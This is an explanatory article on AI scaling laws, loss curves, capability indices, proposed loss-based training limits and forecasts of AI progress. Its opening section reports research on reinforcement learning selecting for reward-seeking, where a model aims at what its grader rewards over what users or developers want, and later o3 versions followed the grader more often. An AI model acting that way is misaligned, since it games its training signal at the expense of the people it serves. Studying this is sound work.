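Reinforcement learning can also change how a model behaves while it solves problems. Any trait that appears more often in high-scoring attempts tends to become more common, whether or not the developer wanted it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) describes these pressures with a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that.

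A rough count makes the prediction plausible. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind benefits from 1,000 of them. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it benefits from only 10. A strategy that works everywhere benefits from all 10,000 in both cases. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, expresses this as a scaling law. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking prevails, and the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

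The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of o3 from different stages of training that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. This result doesn't refute the framework, because it comes from a one-person course project and Olmo's training differs from o3's. But it counts against a general rule that more reinforcement learning brings more reward-seeking.

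Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework on several training set-ups, but the framework came out only on 3 December 2026, and its developers ran these tests themselves. Many groups have fitted loss laws and corrected one another's mistakes. The framework's prediction about varied training gives only a direction. To be comparable to loss laws, the framework would need to forecast how common a trait will be after a much larger run.

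### Tested over a factor of two or three

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The reinforcement-learning forecasts by Khatri's and Cheng's groups reach two to three times the compute used in the fit. They also extrapolate a run already under way, which is more like predicting the end of a loss curve from its first half than predicting a large model's performance from small ones. Tan's forecast for the 72-billion-parameter model does extrapolate from smaller models, but only by a factor of about two in size, and within one model family and one subject.

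The constants also apply more narrowly, because each ceiling belongs to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. Khatri and colleagues leave laws covering pretraining compute, model size and training data to future work. Charts of reasoning time have an even weaker basis, since the best-known ones have no numbers on the compute axis. Developers can't yet use these fits to predict a larger model's ceiling before training it.

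## What the loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show

Leading developers rarely publish the losses of their largest models, so outsiders have mostly studied scaling on small or open ones. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence of one simple thing, a predictor trained on a very large body of data. On this view, much of the progress in AI comes from training better predictors. Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic replied twelve days later with Anthropic's loss curve.

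### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI tested every base model on the same held-out code from its own codebase and gave the results as log-perplexity, or loss. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, and other press accounts list the main values, all approximate:

| Loss, nats per token | Perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
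| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A run of new results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, of a kind nobody can yet name |

These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94 on web text because code is more predictable than prose, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared. A model with a loss of 0.76 could compress the same code into about 23% less space than a model with a loss of 0.99.

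According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions suddenly began appearing one after another in the company's internal chat. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could see a similarly sudden run of results as early as 2027, once AI systems contribute seriously to it.

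The last row of the table is an extrapolation. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, or how low the loss on this code can go. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. As with the thresholds that Du's group found, someone has to train a model to a given loss to find out what it can do.

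The loss levels are also specific to one company's models at one time. The models that solved open problems relied on post-training and long reasoning as well as the base model, and the base model's loss does not measure either. A model with a loss of 0.76 and the post-training methods of 2023 might not have solved any of the problems.

### A break in time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The analysis plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. According to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open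 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR has since put the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

A break of this kind need not break a scaling law, which relates loss to compute and not to dates. Suppose that a company's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it equals C₀·g^t, and the law becomes

L − E = A·C₀^(−α)·g^(−αt)

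The rate at which the loss falls, per year, is then

α·ln(g)·(L − E)

If g, the yearly growth factor of effective compute, is constant, the loss should fall more slowly each year as it nears the floor E. Under an unchanged law, the fall can speed up only if g rises. For the loss to fall seven times as fast from the same level, ln(g) has to be seven times larger. If effective compute had been growing by a third each year, it would have to start growing about 7.5-fold each year.

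Readers can't calculate how much effective compute grew from the curve alone, because the answer depends on the unknown floor. With an exponent of 0.15, as in the published Chinchilla formula, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 requires about 3 times the effective compute if the floor is zero, 9 times if it is 0.4, and 66 times if it is 0.6. A change in the exponent could also have sped up the fall. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's chart but asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot could show whether one law covers all thirteen models.

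The slow decline in loss before 2026 was also uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022 and March 2023, and then hardly moved. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, and Mowshowitz notes that even GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better. The slope of 0.022 a year therefore averages one quick fall and a long plateau. The pace of 2026 is about twice that of the first fall, which makes it look less unusual, although this comparison uses only two rounded values.

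The main exception to the plateau was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, with a loss of about 0.876. OpenAI's o3 came out two months later with a higher loss. A chart of loss by release date therefore depends partly on what size of model a company chooses to release.

### What could have caused it

More training compute may explain why OpenAI's loss fell faster. OpenAI hasn't published how much it used, but Anthropic, whose loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, offers some evidence. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report, quotes his statement. If he is right, better data and methods probably account for a good part of Anthropic's progress.

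OpenAI may also have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI was widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements at once and then used computing capacity it had previously been unable to use. Outsiders estimate that large runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for another. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

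Anthropic's curve somewhat supports this explanation. According to Techkoll, METR considers Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. A backlog of improvements can be used only once, so if gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again.

A more consequential possibility is that AI systems are now speeding up the research. OpenAI's agents independently completed 23% of a set of research tasks that the company expected to take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in October. Some researchers who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra said that important ideas came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI help could well have kept the loss falling later in the year. It is a weaker explanation for the break in February, because the agents were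 still failing at most of these tasks and much of the work behind the new models was already done.

### Doubts about the measurement

Some of the pattern might come from how OpenAI counted tokens. GPT-4o used a larger vocabulary than the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the change. A larger vocabulary splits the same code into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If, for illustration, GPT-4o's vocabulary needed 5% fewer tokens, its loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale, which is 0.05 below GPT-4's loss instead of 0.006. An uncorrected change would make the plateau look flatter than it was and exaggerate the later acceleration, but it wouldn't produce the fall in 2026.

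OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. This matters less for comparing models, because they all predict the same code and an unusually difficult file is difficult for each of them. The fall from o3's level to 0.76 is also about seven times the 0.02 variation that Kaplan's group expected from random starting values. However, results on a small set of one company's code can't show how much the models improved at predicting anything else.

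Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement. One reason to suspect this is that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Changing the test set more than doubled Magic's efficiency estimates, which shows that such differences can be large.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tests Ord's objection on open models. Ivanov measured the losses of base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and replacing one with another hardly changed his results. This makes Ord's objection less pressing, though OpenAI's training data could have shifted further towards code than the data used for these models. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the same curve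 for ordinary prose.

### One score from many benchmarks

To compare loss with ability, analysts need a measure that covers many years. Single benchmarks don't last long enough, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models score near 100% on the easy ones. A capability index combines them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which gives each model an ability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s, so that

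expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A fitting program sets all the values together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can appear on one scale, as long as other models link their tests. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

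The scores are less exact than they look, especially for older models. GPT-4 scores 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. METR has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), which accompanies the evaluations described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic uses a version called AECI.

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, used AECI scores in his reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But models with almost the same loss have had very different scores. The table gives losses and AECI scores as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists them, with Epoch AI's scores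 for comparison:

| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024 version of 3.5) | | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 to 129.8, depending on the version |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

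From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score on AECI, Anthropic's index, rose by 22 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Large-scale reinforcement learning produced most of this gain. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Epoch AI's scores follow the same pattern, so it isn't specific to Anthropic's index.

The table also contains some evidence that loss predicts ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and neither is a reasoning model, although nine months of improvements in post-training may have contributed. Anthropic's curve runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Loss predicts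 ability fairly well between models with similar post-training, but badly when their post-training differs.

### Breaks that don't line up

Loss and ability did not move together at OpenAI, as their trends changed at different times. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, a change that roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was flat then. When the loss began to fall steeply in February 2026, neither ECI nor MCI showed a matching change in trend.

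The dates of such breaks are only approximate. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the fitted break that it supposedly helps to explain. The frontier trend also depends on which company leads. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread with comments added in late 2026, separates the trend by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and because OpenAI then led the field, the whole frontier seemed to speed up. Anthropic's scores roughly doubled their pace only in late 2025. According to 虎嗅网, METR estimates Anthropic's pace since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier trend.

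Many people attribute Anthropic's break to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests a more mundane explanation, that large-scale reinforcement learning gave each company a single boost and reached Anthropic later. Each company would then have accelerated once, rather than the frontier accelerating twice. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained about 7 points over its predecessor in February 2025 with hardly any change in loss. If that gain came from reinforcement learning, the method was improving Anthropic's models well before the break.

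There are also too few models to determine the shape of the curve. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways and found that a sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the points quite well. METR's assessment counts against a jump with no change in slope.

In a note dated 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggested that OpenAI's loss and the indices disagree because models differ in a second ability, how well they use additional output tokens. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so this ability affects the scores but not the loss. If they are right, OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from better use of tokens, and its progress in 2026 came more from better base models.

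METR describes the note as unfinished work that had less review than its reports. The explanation also requires a coincidence, because the indices would have kept rising at an even pace only if gains from reasoning slowed by about as much as gains from pretraining sped up. Others could test it by making models answer immediately, without any written reasoning. If the explanation is right, the models' scores should show a break in early 2026 like the one in the loss. An OpenAI study published on 10 November gives this some support, since it found that models get better at complex reasoning without writing it out as pretraining loss falls.

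### How much ability improves at a fixed loss

Kaplan's table shows that ability can improve at a fixed loss, and Ivanov has estimated how fast. He took every open reasoning model that had an ECI score and an available base model, apart from one that was too large for his machine. This left 19 models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjusting the losses for differences in vocabulary, he fitted

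ECI = a − b·L + c·t

where L is the loss of the base model and t is the release date of the finished one. The constant c gives the yearly improvement among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Gaining the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take a year and a half at the open models' rate and almost three years at the fixed-loss rate.

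The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the first covers all 19 models and the second covers only the leaders. The fit also can't separate the effects of loss and date very precisely, because there are so few models and later ones tend to have lower losses. When Ivanov restricted the data to one company's models, the estimate changed more, although 52% was still within the margin of error.

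### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the curve to propose that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. Developers would not train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. He did not specify a threshold for the first limit in his post, and no company has signed an agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. METR's Ajeya Cotra also welcomed it and called perplexity a natural basis for limits.

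Governments and companies are most familiar with the alternative, a limit on training compute. A limit on loss has the advantage of also covering better methods, because it counts any improvement in prediction, however the developer achieved it. If McCandlish is right that Claude models keep advancing with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a compute limit at that level would not have stopped them.

Kaplan sees three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, as his table shows. The second is that developers can change the loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. A company trying to stay within a limit could make its loss look high in subtler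 ways.

The remaining drawback is how developers would respond to the limit. Kaplan expects them to work more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds a point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the wait to look for better ways to train. The next model after the limit was lifted might then be a bigger step than any the limit had delayed.

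Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the pattern in open models holds for the leading companies. The estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve their base models. Under a limit, they would move people and compute to post-training, and ability at a fixed loss might rise faster than 6.9 points a year. But gains from a frozen base model might run out, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, and the limit would then slow progress by more than half. Ivanov isn't sure that his result would carry over.

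The two companies disagree, but both want to use measures other than loss. Pachocki had already noted that loss does not capture gains from reasoning at the time of use, and he wanted to combine loss with other measures. Anthropic proposes to track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

A common limit would still require companies to measure loss on the same test. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, so a loss of 0.70 at one company has no known equivalent at the other, and outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Mowshowitz argues that separate tests are good enough to begin with, because the trend in loss across one company's models is already informative. A company could use that trend to limit itself, but nobody could use it to check that two companies had stopped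 at the same point.

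## How a forecast of AI capabilities is built from scaling laws

A scaling law relates loss to compute, so it can't by itself predict when a model will be able to do a particular thing. To predict that, a forecaster first estimates growth in compute from growth in spending, then adjusts for better methods and data to get effective compute. The scaling law converts effective compute into a predicted loss, and another rule converts that loss into predicted abilities. The forecast date is when those abilities first include the one in question. An error at any step changes the date, but some errors change it much more than others.

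### From spending to compute

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of training frontier language models grows 3.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in training compute of about 5.2-fold a year. This is only a rough check because the periods differ, but it agrees with Epoch AI's direct estimate of 5-fold yearly growth since 2020 (90% interval 4-fold to 6-fold).

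These rates describe the past, so a forecaster who extends them has to assume that companies will keep raising their spending. They also describe the largest models, which not every leading company trains. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas Anthropic's chief architect puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP.

### From compute to effective compute

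If a new training recipe gets the same result as an old one with a third of the compute, each FLOP counts as three. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better algorithms, data and training techniques in these efficiency gains. Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, so if compute grows 5-fold and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

Efficiency is harder to measure than compute because it requires estimating how much compute an older training recipe would have needed for the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed halves every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast the price of a given level of performance fell among open models, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and got about 3-fold. Dario Amodei,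 Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4-fold in 2025. The figures are close, but one is a guess, and the other two come from models that differ in many ways at once.

A controlled experiment avoids that problem. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Ultra-FineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick out useful pages. Patel and Han compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because comparing losses would have been unfair when each model had learned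 from different text.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent. A statistical model that added an effect for the data to an effect for the recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

Multiplied together, the gains in training efficiency come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the usual estimate of 3-fold a year, which would compound to 729-fold over the same period.

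The size of the experiment may explain much of the gap. Chinchilla used almost 60,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest models. They point out that many new designs mainly made large runs possible, by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory, which is of little benefit to a small run. The gains from better data, by contrast, may shrink as models grow. A small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality, especially if strict filtering would force it to repeat the same pages dozens of times. The benchmarks also added noise, and the experiment covers neither synthetic data nor post-training. It is good evidence that data mattered more than design in small models, but much weaker evidence about their relative importance in frontier models.

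### From effective compute to a date

With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the exponent of 0.05 found by Kaplan's group means that loss falls by about 13% a year. The exponent of 0.15 in Hoffmann's published formula means a fall of about 33%, but only in the part of the loss above a fixed floor. Kaplan's fit has no floor, so the 13% applies to the whole loss and is the larger improvement. Starting from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats, loss would fall by 0.25 nats in the first year under Kaplan's exponent and by 0.08 under Hoffmann's. The choice of formula therefore changes the predicted fall in loss threefold, before any estimate of abilities is made.

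Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and that an ability appears once the reducible loss is k times smaller than today. With exponent α, the wait in years is

t = ln k / (α·ln g)

For an invented ability that appears when the reducible loss has halved, 15-fold growth and an exponent of 0.15 give 0.69/(0.15 × 2.71), or about 1.7 years. Varying the assumptions gives:

| Assumption varied | Range | Years until the ability appears |
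|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 24-fold to 11-fold | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Exponent | 0.18 to 0.12 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Required cut in reducible loss | 30% to 70% | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| All of them together | | 0.6 to 4.2 |

The range for growth combines Epoch AI's interval for compute with the lowest and highest of the three efficiency estimates. The top of the range is more than twice the bottom, but this shifts the date by only about six months because the formula uses the logarithm of growth. Uncertainty about which loss the ability requires shifts the date by two years, and even that understates the usual uncertainty, because forecasters seldom know the required loss in advance.

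The loss required for a given ability also changes over time, because post-training improves abilities at a fixed loss. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A gain of 20 points takes 3.3 years at the slower rate and 1.4 years at the faster one. A forecaster in early 2024 who assumed the slower rate could have predicted that gain almost two years too late, even with every number about pretraining right.

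The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that the claim people care about, that larger models will gain new abilities, is not yet testable. Measurements can refute a power law for loss, but they can't refute this claim unless someone specifies which abilities will appear and when. This is a fair objection to general enthusiasm about scale, but it doesn't apply to a forecast that names a task, a score and a date.

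### Extending a trend in abilities: the time horizon

Many forecasters skip loss and extend a trend in abilities directly. This avoids the least reliable step, predicting abilities from loss, but they understand less about why the trend holds and so about when it might stop.

The best-known trend of this kind is in METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures it. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success on a task of length t, which one can write as

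p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The constant b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h/4^(1/b), or a quarter of h if b is 1.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. An AI with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do any two hours of a professional's job. The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee could do in two hours, and a program can check the results. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

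METR (2026) recalculated the horizons in January 2026 with more long tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejected an S-curve because growth shows no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would greatly change the fitted ceiling.

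By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, an update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which works out to roughly tenfold growth a year.

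Progress was less impressive on tasks where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation designs have improved somewhat, as METR rates Claude Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar", while those from models a year earlier were clearly below it.

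### How much weight the trend can bear

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not necessarily add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was almost constant across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparently fast progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore due to the tasks rather than to improvements in the models.

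The times humans take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and relied on estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for these estimates, failed human attempts and differences between people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a shift of that size would move a forecast date by only a little over four months.

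The discrepancy between benchmark tasks and ordinary work is larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. Naam finds the gap has been growing.

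Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from capability-index scores, so an error in the conversion would change the ratio, and some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone. But there is also a gap in OpenAI's results. Its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on that work, compared with a week on METR's tasks. Anyone using the trend to predict when AI will replace a kind of worker needs a separate estimate of this gap.

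### How past forecasts have done

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organised a contest in which paid forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years early. The paper that introduced MATH had extended the trend in model size and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. Minerva had 540 billion parameters, but it also trained further on scientific and mathematical text, wrote out its steps, and took the most common answer from many attempts, which the trend did not account for.

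Early forecasts based on compute underestimated how quickly training methods would improve. In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford that much. Her median date was 2050. The report assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated that it halved every eight months. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

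Predictions of a plateau around 2024 were partly right. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin noted in June 2024 that sceptics expected loss to stop falling soon. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved less on its predecessor than GPT-4 had. The loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat over this period, but the loss of Anthropic's models kept falling. OpenAI's models also still gained abilities quickly through reinforcement learning.

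Forecasts of time horizons have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes having seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of that year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within two months, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, though with an interval from 5.3 to 66, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Her new guess was over 100 hours. A horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, in November would fall between her two guesses, near the top of her original range.

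Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The November figure is still about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown has not happened so far.

Time horizons for tasks done without written reasoning jumped well above their trend. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

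More of these forecasts underestimated progress than overestimated it, but this sample is biased because people are more likely to write about a surprise. Most of the misses happened because something outside the trend changed while the trend itself continued. The change was a new way of training, a better use of computing time or a faster rate of improvement.

### Text, chips, power and money

Each input can grow only so much, and text is the hardest to expand. Patel and Han point out that developers can filter a fixed collection only so far, and that nobody is producing another internet's worth of text. If most pretraining progress has come from data, that progress would stall unless synthetic text can replace new human writing. They didn't test whether it can, but they have no particular reason to think it can't.

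The supply of chips limits training compute in the longer term. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, about half the growth rate of training compute. A developer can keep training compute growing faster than its total capacity for a while by giving its largest run a bigger share. If the largest run uses 5% of a company's capacity today and both growth rates continue, it will need all of that company's capacity in four to five years.

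Power and construction determine how quickly new sites open. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a 2.5-fold increase in just over a year, again slower than 5-fold growth.

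Funding may be the first limit on the growth of training runs. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $500 million today would be followed by one costing $21 billion in three years and $75 billion in four. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the current trends to continue through 2030.

In the worked example, if compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold while efficiency keeps improving 3-fold, the wait lengthens from 1.7 years to 2.3. It would be longer still if efficiency gains also slowed, which is likely if some of the best new methods only help in larger training runs.

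### When AI does the research

The forecast so far assumes that methods improve at a steady rate. If AI systems do the research, that rate depends on their abilities, so the abilities being forecast also affect one of the forecast's inputs.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, and interviewed staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of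 the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

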